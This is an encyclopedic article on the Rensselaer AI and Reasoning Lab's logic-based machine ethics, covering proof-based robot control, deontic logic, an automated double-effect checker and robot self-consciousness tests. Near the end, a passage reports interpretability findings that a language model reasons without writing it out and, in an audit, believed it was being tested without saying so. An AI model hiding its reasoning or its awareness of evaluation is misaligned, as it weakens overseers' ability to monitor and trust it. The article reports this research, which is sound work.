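# The Rensselaer AI and Reasoning Lab and Logic-Based Machine Ethics

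## The laboratory and its 2006 proposal for robots that act only on proof

The Rensselaer AI and Reasoning (RAIR) Lab is a research group at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in Troy, New York. Its director is Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher by training who holds posts in cognitive science, computer science and management. The lab practises logicist AI, in which programs represent knowledge as formulas in a formal logic and act on what they can prove from those formulas. Since the mid-2000s it has applied this approach to machine ethics, the field that studies how machines could tell permissible actions from impermissible ones.

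Under the lab's central proposal, human overseers choose an ethical code, meaning any collection of ethical rules and principles, and a robot may perform only actions that it can prove permissible under that code. A first version appeared in the papers of a machine ethics symposium held by AAAI (2005), the American society for AI research. *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) then set out the general method that the lab's later ethics work builds on.

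### People and funding

Konstantine Arkoudas designed the proof languages that the lab used at the time, and Paul Bello had just finished a doctorate there. Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu, who earned his doctorate at the lab in 2013, wrote most of the later ethics papers with Bringsjord. The RAIR Lab's list of members now lists Govindarajulu at Meta and Bello at the US Naval Research Laboratory. Bringsjord is still director, and Bram van Heuveln is assistant director. The lab also has two doctoral students who work on automated reasoning. Daniel Obolensky, the associate director of robotics research, lists large language models among his interests, which is unexpected at a lab committed to logic-based AI.

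Much of the money has come from the American military. An Air Force research laboratory helped pay for the 2006 paper, and ExpertFile, a directory of speakers, lists the Office of Naval Research and the defence research agency DARPA among Bringsjord's sponsors, along with IBM, the National Science Foundation and the Templeton Foundation. Rensselaer's *Selmer Bringsjord* page gives a total of more than $27 million. That figure includes every award on which he was principal or co-principal investigator, so it does not measure the lab's spending on ethics.

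In May 2014 the Office of Naval Research announced a five-year, $7.5 million grant for Tufts, Brown, Yale, Georgetown and Rensselaer to study moral competence in robots, as Smithsonian magazine's *Can Killer Robots Learn to Follow the Rules of War?* reported. Matthias Scheutz of Tufts led the project. Bello, Bringsjord's co-author in 2006, was the navy's programme officer, according to Rensselaer's announcement.

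Bringsjord's group designed the ethical reasoning as a stack of four layers. *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* (Bringsjord and Giancola, 2019), a set of lecture slides, reproduces the design. The bottom layer checks quickly and shallowly whether a situation raises an ethical question. If it does, the second layer looks for a similar case that the system has already decided. The third searches for proofs in the deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC), a richer logic that the lab later used for most of its ethics work. The fourth adds conditionals about what would have happened if things had gone differently.

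For its share of the work, the RAIR Lab describes a simulated robot with a duty to give health packs to injured soldiers. The robot meets two soldiers but has only one pack. Its program detects the dilemma, looks for a way round it, such as splitting the pack, and forces a choice if it finds none. The lab built this in response to a robot by Alan Winfield and colleagues that wavered between two stand-ins for people in danger and saved neither.

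The Tufts HRI Lab, Scheutz's group, promised that the project would end with demanding demonstrations of robots acting ethically under shifting conditions and competing values. Its project page still describes those demonstrations in the future tense. The results on the page are videos and many papers, the latest from 2019.

### Why the lab wants proof

Bringsjord and Giancola claim that any agent that is powerful, autonomous and intelligent is dangerous, which they call the PAID problem. They write this as an equation, which is a slogan they do not derive, but the worry behind it is a common one. When a machine that controls drugs or weapons errs, it can do far more harm than a weak machine before anyone steps in. In CIO's *AI researcher says amoral robots pose a danger to humanity*, Bringsjord says he fears both that people will make machines do evil and that machines will do it on their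 own.

Giving the robots rules does not remove either danger, because rules can require terrible acts. Bringsjord and his co-authors imagine a hospital robot whose code requires it to disconnect a patient's life support and give the organs to several other people. Some versions of act utilitarianism, the theory that one should always do whatever has the best total result, would support such a code. A robot that followed it would kill the patient after validly proving that the code required it. The proof guarantees only that the robot conforms to the code, whose quality depends on the people who chose it.

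Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, found in three experiments that it was remarkably easy to turn an ethical robot into an unethical one. The lab's defence against tampering is to put the ethical reasoning into the robot's operating system. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, argue that safeguards in higher-level software leave room for unforeseen misconduct, and that only an "ethical substrate" to which all other software must conform keeps the chosen ethical code in force. This would hinder a hacker or a rogue module, but it wouldn't stop an owner from choosing a bad ethical code at the start.

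Bringsjord's second complaint about rules, made in Rensselaer's announcement, is that no finite set written in advance can cover every situation in war. He says an autonomous robot must therefore be able to reason on board from general principles to the case in front of it.

### Proof and deontic logic

A formal logic consists of an alphabet of symbols, a grammar that determines which strings of symbols are formulas, and rules of inference for deriving new formulas from existing ones. The usual connectives are ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or), → (if … then) and ↔ (if and only if). A proof of a formula P from a set of formulas Φ is a sequence of permitted inferences that starts from Φ and ends with P, and logicians write Φ ⊢ P when one exists. One can show that no proof exists by describing a counter-model, a situation in which every formula in Φ is true and P is false. A theorem prover is a program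 that searches for proofs.

The lab prefers natural deduction, a style of proof that makes suppositions and later discharges them, much as people do when they argue. One example is a proof of (p → q) → (¬q → ¬p), a theorem that the Logic Theorist, one of the first AI programs, proved in 1956. Suppose p → q and ¬q. Now suppose p as well. Then q follows from the first supposition and contradicts the second. So p must be false, and discharging the other two suppositions in turn yields the theorem. Students at Rensselaer wrote such proofs in Arkoudas's language NDL, which treats logic as a kind of programming. The student runs the proof, and the system returns the theorem if every step is sound.

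Many theorem provers use resolution, a different method whose output is nearly unreadable to anyone who does not work with it professionally. Bringsjord and his co-authors rejected it for robots because they wanted human overseers to be able to follow the machine's reasoning.

To talk about ethics, a logic needs at least one modal operator, a symbol placed before a statement to say that it is known, believed, intended or obligatory. Standard deontic logic, the textbook system, has the operator ○, and ○P means that it ought to be the case that P. It has three axioms:

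- A1: every tautology, that is, every formula whose form alone makes it true.
- A2: ○(P → Q) → (○P → ○Q). If it ought to be that P implies Q, then if P ought to be, so ought Q.
- A3: ○P → ¬○¬P. If P ought to be, its opposite is not something that ought to be.

The logic also has two rules of inference. Modus ponens gives Q from P and P → Q. The other rule gives ○P from P, but only when P is a theorem. Without that restriction, the fact that somebody is lying would imply that he ought to lie.

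This system represents only states of affairs that ought to obtain, not agents or actions, so it is poorly suited to controlling a robot. The 2006 method therefore uses a logic by the philosopher John Horty, with axioms by Yuko Murakami. Its two operators can be written as Does(a, P), "agent a sees to it that P", and Ought(a, P), "agent a ought to see to it that P". The lab encoded Murakami's system in Athena, another of Arkoudas's languages, according to the survey *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020).

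### The method

The overseers first choose the ethical code, C. Bringsjord and his co-authors express no preference among ethical theories and allow blends, such as a utilitarian rule for painkiller doses with a duty-based rule for mercy killing. C must also classify the procedures of the robot's workplace as permissible, obligatory or forbidden, because a general principle about harm contains no rules about surgery.

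Next, engineers translate C into formulas of a chosen logic. They add two sets of formulas with no ethical content. One states general truths about time, events, actions and agents (that "later than" is transitive, for example), and the other describes the particular setting, including the floor plan of the hospital. The three sets form the theory from which the robot reasons. The robot must have a proof that each meaningful action it takes is at least permissible. It must also perform every action that is obligatory for it, subject to ties and conflicts.

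When the machinery returns no verdict, the robot suspends its behaviour and consults its human overseers, who work out the answer with an interactive reasoning system such as Athena or the lab's own Slate. The system has to let a person query theorem provers and programs that search for counter-models, and then reason about the answers. In slides for a talk that year, *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!*, Bringsjord (2006) wrote that human help is needed because machines are "such dim reasoners".

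Bringsjord and his co-authors give three reasons for choosing logic over AI's other tools. First, ethicists already work by stating theories and dilemmas in declarative sentences and reasoning over them. Second, computer science grew out of logic, which has served it extremely well. The third and most important reason is trust. Software may be judged trustworthy because it does well in repeated tests, but it can pass every test and still fail on the next run. A proof avoids this problem because true premises guarantee a true conclusion.

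That contrast holds up to a point. But a hospital robot's premises include claims about which patient is in which bed and what a given drug does. People learn such things by observation, so the premises bring back some of the uncertainty that proof was meant to exclude. Bringsjord said in his talk that "Logic is our only hope," but the paper doesn't claim that only logic can work, just that its authors see no other approach.

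### Two robots in intensive care

The paper's worked example is set in 2020. Two robots, R1 and R2, look after two patients overnight. R1 cares for H1, who is on life support and should be taken off it gradually as her strength returns. R2 cares for H2, who is in fair condition but in extreme pain that only a very expensive drug controls. Each robot has one bad action available. R1's action, called *term*, is to end H1's life support without human authorisation in order to obtain organs for five people who will soon die without them. R2's action, called *delay*, is to withhold H2's drug to save the hospital money.

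There are four candidate codes. J is a harsh utilitarian code for the first robot, and J* extends it to the second robot. O is a common-sense code for the second robot, and O* extends it to the first.

- J → Ought(R1, term)
- O → Ought(R2, ¬delay)
- J* → J ∧ Ought(R2, delay)
- O* → O ∧ Ought(R1, ¬term)

The four possible outcomes have ranks in place of numbers, because numbers might suggest that the method presupposes utilitarianism.

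| R1 | R2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| keeps life support on | gives the drug | +!! (best) |
| keeps life support on | delays the drug | − (bad) |
| ends life support | gives the drug | −! (very bad) |
| ends life support | delays the drug | −!! (worst) |

One more premise links what the robots ought to do with what they do. If a robot ought to see to it that it ought to see to it that P, then it does see to it that P. The doubled "ought" marks what is called a stringent obligation in the proposal. Human overseers, working with an interactive system, are responsible for establishing that an obligation is stringent.

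The overseers then check whether each code proves the best outcome. If O* holds, O does too, so R2 ought not to delay the drug and R1 ought not to end life support. Because both obligations are stringent, both robots comply, and the table gives the best outcome, +!!. The other three codes fail. Under J, R1 ends the patient's life support, and J* leads by the same steps to the worst outcome. O fails only because it doesn't cover R1, so the best outcome is possible but not guaranteed. The overseers should therefore install O*.

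The reasoning is correct, and a reader can check it with any standard theorem prover by encoding the deontic operators as functions. *Deontic Logic for Human Reasoning* (2014), by another group with its own prover, uses the two-robot case as an example of the normative systems it studies. Bringsjord and his co-authors had also implemented the example in software, without a robot or hospital.

The example assumes a good deal, though. The overseers have already ranked the outcomes, so the hard ethical judgement comes before the logic. Each robot has exactly two options, and each option has exactly the effects in the table. Most importantly, the example assumes that the robots meet their obligations, although the question that prompted the project was whether a powerful machine would do so. One can defend this assumption as a specification, since a robot will comply if engineers build a controller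 that executes nothing without a proof. But someone would then have to show that the controller meets the specification, which the example does not attempt. The example also compares codes before anyone switches the robots on, rather than showing a robot checking each action for permissibility, as the general method requires.

### Difficulties

Bringsjord and his co-authors end with three problems of their own. The first is that people will fail in their duties even if robots never do, and standard deontic logic breaks down when a duty has gone unmet. Roderick Chisholm, who later supervised Bringsjord's doctorate, showed this in 1963. In the hospital version, let s stand for "Jones performs the lifesaving surgery" and t for "Jones tells the patient that he will":

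1. ○s. Jones ought to perform the surgery.
2. ○(s → t). It ought to be that if he performs it, he tells the patient so.
3. ¬s → ○¬t. If he does not perform it, he ought not to tell the patient that he will.
4. ¬s. He does not perform it.

This situation is ordinary, but it leads to a contradiction. Axiom A2 turns line 2 into ○s → ○t, which with line 1 gives ○t. By axiom A3, ○t implies ¬○¬t, but lines 3 and 4 give ○¬t. In classical logic a contradiction proves everything, so a robot that acts on proof could prove any action permissible. Other deontic logics can handle duties that arise from broken duties, and the researchers were then trying to adapt and mechanise them.

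Speed is the second problem. Proofs tend to take longer in more expressive logics, and even Asimov's first law needs a more expressive logic than the hospital example uses. The authors expected the code, the general axioms and the description of the setting to total no more than four million formulas, and cited work in which machines already reasoned fast enough over sets of that size. But Alonzo Church proved that no program can decide in every case whether a formula of first-order logic, the ordinary logic of "all" and "some", is provable. A robot may therefore search for a proof without ever learning that none exists, and stopping to consult humans can also be harmful in an emergency.

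Finally, the method is useless where nobody can state an ethical code. The authors accept this and conclude that engineers should not send robots into life-or-death situations if ethicists and computer scientists cannot express the governing principles in plain language.

Briggs's 2012 paper from Scheutz's laboratory at Tufts, *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, raised a difficulty that would remain even if all three were solved. Even a robot with a perfect ethical reasoner has to turn what it sees and hears into the facts on which that reasoner works. To isolate this difficulty, Briggs gives the robot only one ethical rule, that it must not knock down a tower of soda cans that does not belong to its operator. The robot refuses an order to knock down somebody else's red tower, but it will knock the same tower down if ordered to go straight ahead while the tower is in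 its path, because nobody told it what driving forward would do. A programmer can add that inference, but then needs others for hidden towers and for towers that topple into each other. This is a form of the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which consequences of an action matter without working through all of them.

The second half of the objection concerns deception. A robot that trusts its operator will destroy the tower if the operator says its sensor is faulty and the tower is really green. If the designers make it trust its own sensors instead, the operator can claim that the owner has just given the tower away. If they make it disbelieve everything the operator says after one improper order, it becomes useless to an honest person who merely forgot which tower was which. Briggs concludes that the robot needs a theory of mind to work out whether the operator knows the rule,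 understands what the order would do, and wants it done anyway. It must judge this largely from what the operator says, even though the operator's honesty is in doubt.

The lab came closest to replying in a 2021 paper by Bringsjord and colleagues, which describes an "adjudicator" program that receives incompatible reports from several artificial agents. The program weighs the arguments behind the reports, withdraws conclusions when better ones arrive, and recommends an action to humans. Its logic also has operators for what agents believe and perceive, which could be used to build a theory of mind. The adjudicator helps when reports conflict, but the lie about the gift of the tower conflicts with nothing the robot knows, so the program would have nothing to adjudicate. Solving the frame problem still depends on supplying the right axioms. Briggs did not think either problem insoluble, and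 later worked with Scheutz, within the navy project, on how robots should refuse orders.

### Other approaches to machine conduct

Under the 2006 proposal, people write the ethics down and machines prove compliance, but other approaches divide the labour differently. Franz's *EthEl*, a software vendor's page about an eldercare robot, describes a program that learns its ethical principle from cases, and an article in Scientific American defends such learning for limited domains, where most ethicists agree on what is permissible. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object that systems built on intuitions about cases must deal with conflicting intuitions. They derive principles in modal logic from the conditions under which an agent's reasons are coherent. Their technique is close to Rensselaer's, but they commit themselves to a duty-based ethics, while the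 lab leaves that choice to the overseers. Developers of large language models mostly rely on training, guided by human ratings of the model's answers or a written list of principles. They can test the resulting disposition but cannot prove it, and Bringsjord rejected that kind of assurance in 2006. Recent work on provably safe AI revives his demand for proof in a different form. It requires a mathematical model of the world, a formal specification of safety and a checkable proof that a system meets it, and it usually allows the system itself to be a trained network. Briggs's objection applies there too, since such a proof covers the world only as the model describes it.

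## Ethical principles written in logic and tested by simulation

A proof that a robot's action is permissible can use only what the robot's logic can express. The logic of the 2006 hospital example had operators for what an agent does and ought to do, but none for what it knows, believes or intends, which many ethical principles depend on. The lab therefore developed a family of richer logics, the cognitive calculi, and chose one, DCEC, for ethics. Its most detailed result is a 2017 program for the doctrine of double effect. Under this doctrine, an act with good and bad effects may be permissible if the harm is neither intended nor a means to the good effect, and the good sufficiently outweighs the harm.

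### The deontic cognitive event calculus

DCEC extends the event calculus, an older logic for reasoning about change over time. As in many programming languages, every object in DCEC has a type. The types include agents, moments, events, and action types such as *running*. A fluent is a state of the world that events can start or end. For example, dead(Jack) is a fluent, and Holds(dead(Jack), 5) means that Jack is dead at time 5.

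The operators for mental states and duties take an agent and a time:

- K(a, t, φ): agent a knows at time t that φ.
- B(a, t, φ), D(a, t, φ) and I(a, t, φ): a believes, desires or intends that φ.
- O(a, t, φ, χ): at time t, a ought to bring about χ if the situation is φ.

Other operators cover perception, communication and common knowledge. They can be nested, so the logic can represent what John believes about Mary's beliefs.

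Tying each obligation to a situation is meant to prevent contradictions like the one in Chisholm's puzzle. In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) say that their operator blocks the standard list of such contradictions. Another rule makes the agents in this logic conscientious by definition. If an agent believes that it is in situation φ, and correctly believes that it ought to bring about χ in φ, one can infer that it intends χ.

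### Knowledge and the owner of the knife

A simpler design would treat "knows" as an ordinary predicate, like "is taller than". Govindarajulu and Bringsjord show with a murder case why this fails. A detective, a, knows that the killer is whoever owns the knife. Moe owns it, but the detective doesn't know that Moe is the killer:

1. K(a, Killer(owner(knife)))
2. ¬K(a, Killer(Moe))
3. Moe = owner(knife)

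Ordinary first-order logic lets one replace a term with another that refers to the same thing. Lines 1 and 3 then give K(a, Killer(Moe)), which contradicts line 2, although all three lines can be true together.

Encoding all the rules for knowledge inside first-order logic avoids the contradiction but can make proofs extremely slow. The lab's theorem prover, ShadowProver, instead uses a technique called shadowing. Before calling an ordinary first-order prover, it swaps each formula that begins with a modal operator for a single plain symbol. Line 1 becomes something like A₁ and line 2 becomes ¬A₂. Neither symbol contains the knife's owner or Moe, so there is nothing to substitute. If the ordinary prover finds no proof, ShadowProver applies the rules for belief, obligation and so on to the original formulas, adds the results, and tries again. It stops when the rules produce nothing new. Spectra,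 the lab's planner, uses ShadowProver to reason about sequences of actions.

*On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) describes the algorithm for a small part of DCEC. The authors had not yet proved that it finds all and only the conclusions that the rules allow, a serious gap because the case for the whole approach rests on proof. The algorithm's first-order steps use resolution, which Bringsjord and his co-authors had rejected in 2006 as too hard to read. The 2019 paper still lists understandable explanations among the requirements for an ethical reasoner, but its algorithm meets those requirements only in part.

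### Double effect as a set of conditions

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord chose the doctrine of double effect partly because people seem to follow it. In a 2007 study by Marc Hauser and colleagues, large numbers of participants judged moral dilemmas, and their choices fitted the doctrine whatever their ethical background. The doctrine also has a place in many legal systems.

The formal version takes an agent a, an action α at time t, a situation, a set Γ of background formulas, and a horizon H, the last moment whose effects count. A function μ gives each fluent a utility at each moment. The action complies with the doctrine if four conditions hold:

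- F1: α is not forbidden.
- F2: the net utility of α's effects, added up from t + 1 to H, is greater than a positive threshold γ.
- F3: a intends at least one good effect (F3a) and no bad one (F3b).
- F4: no bad effect is a means to a good effect.

A fifth condition, F5, would require that the agent prefer not to be in the situation and not to have to act. The researchers think F5 captures an important part of the doctrine that no earlier rigorous treatment had discussed. They left it out of the program because it requires counterfactual reasoning, which is hard to compute. Without it, the program would approve an agent that was glad to face the dilemma, as long as the agent did not intend the harm.

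F4 needs a definition of "means". The researchers' idea is to remove the entities involved in one effect and see whether the other effect still follows. If someone throws a stone at a window, the window breaks. If one deletes every statement about the stone, the window stays whole, so the throw was a means to the breakage. (The printed formula subtracts the wrong set and keeps only the statements that mention the stone, but the explanation in the text is clear.)

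### Two runaway trolleys

The program was tested on two of the trolley problems from Hauser's study. In both, a trolley is heading for two people, P1 and P2, who cannot get off the track in time. In one case, the agent can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill P3. In the other, the agent has no switch but can push P3 in front of the trolley, which will stop it and kill P3. A death has a utility of −1 at each moment, everything else has a utility of 0, and γ is 0.5.

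| | Switching | Pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas in Γ | 39 | 38 |
| Event simulation, no action | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Event simulation, with action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| F1, F2 and F3 | hold | hold |
| F4 | holds | fails |

Only F4 distinguishes the cases. Without P3 on the side track, switching would still save P1 and P2, so P3's death is a side effect. Without P3 in the pushing case, nothing would stop the trolley and P1 and P2 would die, so P3's death counts as a means and the program rejects the push. ShadowProver took 0.49 seconds to prove that switching satisfies F4 and 0.055 seconds to prove that pushing does not.

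F2 is less straightforward than it appears in the table. The printed formula adds the utilities of the fluents the action starts and subtracts those of the fluents it ends. Switching starts one death, which contributes −1 at every later moment. It ends no deaths, because P1 and P2 are still alive when the agent acts. On a literal reading, the total is therefore negative and switching fails F2.

The condition holds only if one compares the run in which the agent acts with the one in which it does nothing, and counts the two deaths in the second run as ended by the action. After all the deaths in both runs have occurred, each moment contributes −1 − (−2) = +1, which is above the threshold. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord simulated both runs and say that the simulations help compute F2, so their program probably makes this comparison. F3a needs the same adjustment because the agent's intended good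 effect is the survival of P1 and P2.

### How much the trolley test shows

The simulation shows that a computer can check the four conditions in seconds and reach the usual verdicts on two standard cases. But the researchers supplied the axioms, the utilities and the duty to save P1 and P2 by hand. They would have liked the agent to derive this duty from more basic premises, but point out that experimenters also tell human subjects to save the pair. The agent's good intention follows from this duty by the rule linking duty to intention. No premise gives the agent a bad intention, so it passes F3b.

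The 2006 proposal required a proof that an action is permissible, whereas F1 holds when there is *no* proof that the action is forbidden, and F3b when there is no proof that the agent intends harm. Leaving out an axiom can therefore make the program more permissive. For example, pushing a man in front of a trolley passes F1 only because nobody wrote down a rule against it. Church's limit on what provers can decide also applies to DCEC. The researchers acknowledge that this limit will eventually cause trouble, but they are cautiously optimistic because software verifiers routinely cope with the same problem.

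They also admit that their definition of "means" is imperfect and becomes unintuitive when both effects involve the same object. This weakness affects one of the doctrine's main uses in medicine. Suppose a painkiller relieves a dying patient but also slows her breathing. Both effects involve the patient, so removing her also removes the relief, and the test would apparently class the slowed breathing as a means to the relief. A hospital robot that relied on the test might refuse to give a drug that the doctrine is often used to justify.

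The program would also have trouble with another of Hauser's cases. Most people and most philosophers accept the switch in his third scenario, although it uses harm as a means, which double effect forbids. The philosopher Frances Kamm proposed the doctrine of triple effect for such cases. It allows harm as a means if the agent does not intend it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that their version of double effect subsumes triple effect, but F4 rules out the acts that Kamm wanted to allow. Dropping F4 would permit those acts, but it would also permit the push, which failed only that condition.

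The lab changed F4 to allow for self-sacrifice. The original condition treats someone who throws herself in front of the trolley like someone who pushes a stranger. Govindarajulu and colleagues describe the amended version, which permits harm as a means if the agent knows that only she herself will suffer it. The logic must then distinguish her knowledge about herself from her knowledge about a person who happens to be her. The small calculus in their paper cannot express this distinction.

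Two other groups had already automated double effect with logic programming, in which a program consists of facts and if-then rules. Fiona Berreby and colleagues chose not to use counterfactuals, while Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya used them to decide whether a harm was a means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord object that both systems lack proper operators for mental states and so risk contradictions like the one about the knife. They also consider Pereira and Saptawijaya's model too simple to express quantities and general statements, though they praise the work and acknowledge that their own test for means is similar. The objection about mental states matters most for agents that reason about one another's beliefs. The trolley cases barely require such reasoning, so they do not show that DCEC does better in practice.

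### Systems that are not built from logic

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord hoped others could add their double-effect checker to existing systems, including neural networks. The checker cannot be added to a black box that reveals only its inputs and outputs. In their example, two self-driving cars have the same utilities and available actions. Each must hit either a person or a dog, and each hits the dog. One car has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Only that car's action violates the doctrine, but an observer would see no difference between the two.

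One also can't simply infer intentions from utilities. Most people would value a million dollars highly without intending to win it, because they know they probably can't. Asking the machine about its intentions means relying on its honesty. The researchers therefore require at least a "gray box", which reveals what the system intends and what it treats as prohibited. A classical planner easily meets the first requirement because its programmer gives it an explicit goal.

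Large language models have no such list of goals to inspect. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, which describes work at the AI company Anthropic, Lindsey (2026) says that what these models write about their own reasoning is also becoming a less dependable guide. He notes that the recent model Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He therefore considers it more urgent to monitor activations, the numbers a network computes internally.

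*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents one way to read a language model's activations. The researchers train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

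This supplies part of a gray box. If such a tool finds an intention to cause harm, that is evidence that the action violates F3b. If it finds none, the action may still violate F3b, because the tool could have missed the intention. Someone would also have to translate the descriptions into DCEC formulas, and the translation could introduce errors.

### Virtue, divine commands and acts beyond duty

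The lab has also applied its method to virtue ethics, in which the right act is what a virtuous person would do. *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh, 2018) follows the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, who holds that people learn virtues by admiring exemplars. In the paper's model, a learner admires another agent's action if the learner is pleased and believes that the action had positive utility. After enough such episodes, the other agent becomes an exemplar. The learner then looks for a type of action that the exemplar performs in similar situations, generalises it, and adopts it. For example, from honesty towards Jack and honesty towards Jill, it would learn honesty towards everyone.

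In the simulation, a learner watches a seller truthfully describe one new item and one old one. When asked about another item, the learner also answers truthfully, after 3.6 seconds of computation. The researchers had told the program that the seller was an exemplar, so the run tested how the learner imitates an exemplar, not how it comes to admire one. The learning rule lets the agent adopt any trait it believes an exemplar has, so if the honest seller always overcharged tourists, the learner could adopt that too. Govindarajulu and colleagues call the model an initial formalisation and leave open where its utilities should come from.

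In 2012 Bringsjord and Joshua Taylor took the same approach to divine-command ethics, in which, roughly, an act is obligatory if and only if God commands it. Bringsjord also devised EH, a hierarchy of actions that F1 uses to decide what counts as forbidden. It includes supererogatory acts, which are good but go beyond duty, such as heroic acts. Another project concerns deontic counteridenticals, such as "If I were you, I would apologise", in which a speaker gives moral advice by imagining being someone else.

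### When reports conflict

The 2017 program assumed that the agent knew the facts for certain. In *Strength Factors*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) relaxed this assumption by proposing five levels of belief, based on Chisholm's theory of knowledge: acceptable, some presumption in favour, beyond reasonable doubt, evident and certain. In their system, a conclusion is only as strong as its weakest premise. They used named levels instead of probabilities, which laypeople often misunderstand, and described the system as a work in progress.

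The 2021 adjudicator program uses a four-level version of this scale. Bringsjord and colleagues tested it on a military squad that must decide whether to destroy a former hospital. Terrorists may be using the building, but civilians may be inside. The adjudicator has to judge whether the attack satisfies the utility condition of double effect:

1. A high-altitude drone detects nobody, so it reports that the attack would do no good.
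2. A faulty low-altitude drone reports that someone is both inside and not inside, and the adjudicator treats it as having no opinion.
3. Wall-penetrating radar detects two people who seem to be assembling a weapon, which supports the attack.
4. The squad repairs the low-altitude drone, which finds that the two are civilians with a car engine.

The adjudicator's belief that the attack fails the condition starts at level 3, falls to 2 and then 1, and returns to 3 after the last report. It correctly recommends against the attack, but part of the support for that recommendation is bad. In this version, other things being equal, a claim is more reasonable if more agents believe it, so the high-altitude drone still counts against the attack at the end, although two later reports have shown that the building is not empty. The two agents that oppose the attack contradict each other on the facts.

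Bringsjord and colleagues anticipate an objection from Arrow's impossibility theorem, which says that no method of combining individual preferences can meet a few reasonable conditions unless one person dictates the result. They reply that their agents send arguments as well as preferences, and the adjudicator weighs those arguments. The hospital scenario gives this reply little support, because its outcome follows from a count of who believes what. Bringsjord and colleagues also concede that they assumed the drones could turn their observations into formulas, a problem they leave to specialists in perception.

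### Human moral judgement

In *On How to Build a Moral Machine* (2013), Bello and Bringsjord urged machine ethicists to make their theories consistent with data on human moral cognition. A machine needs concepts of free will, persons and moral agency to make moral judgements, but philosophers have no agreed account of any of them. Bello and Bringsjord did not expect anyone to build a machine that always did the right thing and could also explain itself to a human colleague.

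The double-effect program partly follows this advice, citing Hauser's data in support of the doctrine. It also cites an experiment by Bertram Malle and colleagues, who found that people judge the same kind of dilemma differently when a robot has to choose. If that is right, evidence about what people allow one another to do does not settle what they would allow a robot to do. By 2021 the lab's aim had moved away from the 2013 plea. Bringsjord and colleagues wrote that they wanted to formalise precise, rational thought, starting from how accomplished mathematicians reason rather than from how people ordinarily think.

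## Experiments with robots, storytelling programs and human subjects

Bringsjord and his collaborators have also put their logic into physical robots, written a program that tells stories, and built a machine that argues dishonestly. Much of this work follows Psychometric AI, the lab's programme of defining intelligence as performance on established tests and building machines that can pass them. In *Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness*, Bringsjord, Licato and colleagues favour this approach because whether a robot can pass a particular test of self-consciousness is an engineering question, while philosophers may argue forever about whether it can be self-conscious.

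The weakness of the approach is that builders who know the test in advance can make a machine that passes it and does little else. Members of the lab have had a similar worry about models of analogy and creativity. The lab's publication list includes a 2015 chapter on the "tailorability concern", which is roughly that such a model succeeds because its designers tailored the input.

### Robots that reason about themselves

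In the mirror test, an experimenter puts a mark on an animal's forehead and watches whether the animal uses its reflection to find the mark. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord built a robot called Cogito to pass this test, and Bringsjord and colleagues give the axioms from the simulation. Cogito waves left and then right. Under one axiom, Cogito knows that another agent is its reflection if that agent makes the same two movements at the same times. Under another, Cogito believes that it has a red splotch if its reflection has one. Cogito doesn't want a splotch and knows that wiping its forehead will remove one, so it wipes.

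The proof is valid, but its first axiom is false. A person who copied both waves would meet the axiom's condition, and since anything an agent knows in DCEC must be true, Cogito could then prove that the person was its reflection.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi proposed a harder test in 2005. A tester has two pills that make a robot unable to speak and three placebos. Two robots get silencing pills and a third gets a placebo. The tester asks each robot which pill it received, and an answer counts only if the robot can prove it.

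In 2015 the lab ran the test in PAGI World, its two-dimensional simulator, and then on three Naos, which are small humanoid robots. The researchers tapped the Naos on the head instead of giving them pills, and muted two of them. The placebo robot, R3, reached its answer as follows:

1. R3 knows that a robot that takes a silencing pill cannot speak afterwards.
2. When the tester asks the question, R3's theorem prover tries to prove that R3 did not take a silencing pill. It fails, because R3 has no evidence either way.
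3. All three robots try to say "I don't know", but only R3 makes a sound.
4. R3 hears itself and adds the fact that it has spoken to its knowledge.
5. The prover tries again. If R3 had taken a silencing pill, it would not have spoken. It did speak, so it did not take one.

In a simplified notation, where t2 is the time of the pill and t4 the time of the reply, the last step goes from

- K(R3, t4, silenced(t2) → ¬speaks(t4)) and
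- K(R3, t4, speaks(t4))

to K(R3, t4, ¬silenced(t2)). R3 then announced, "Sorry, I know now!" The meaning of its earlier words played no part in the proof. It would have worked just as well if R3 had said "hello".

New Scientist ran a headline that July saying a robot was homing in on consciousness. The title of the lab's paper encouraged that sort of coverage, but the paper's second section contains a disclaimer. Bringsjord doesn't believe any of the robots is self-conscious, because he thinks a machine cannot have conscious experience. He and his co-authors claim only to have reproduced the logical structure of self-consciousness well enough to pass a test, and add that some of them may disagree with him about the metaphysics. The RAIR Lab describes what the robot did as "a relatively simple reasoning process" on its own page.

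One can object even to the modest claim, because the builders supplied nearly everything the test was supposed to reveal. They gave the robots the rule about silencing pills, the order of events, and the form of inference used in the last step, which they chose partly to make this proof easier. The program that translated the tester's English question also relied on built-in assumptions that a robot given a pill swallows it and that the tester wants to know what the robot knows when it replies.

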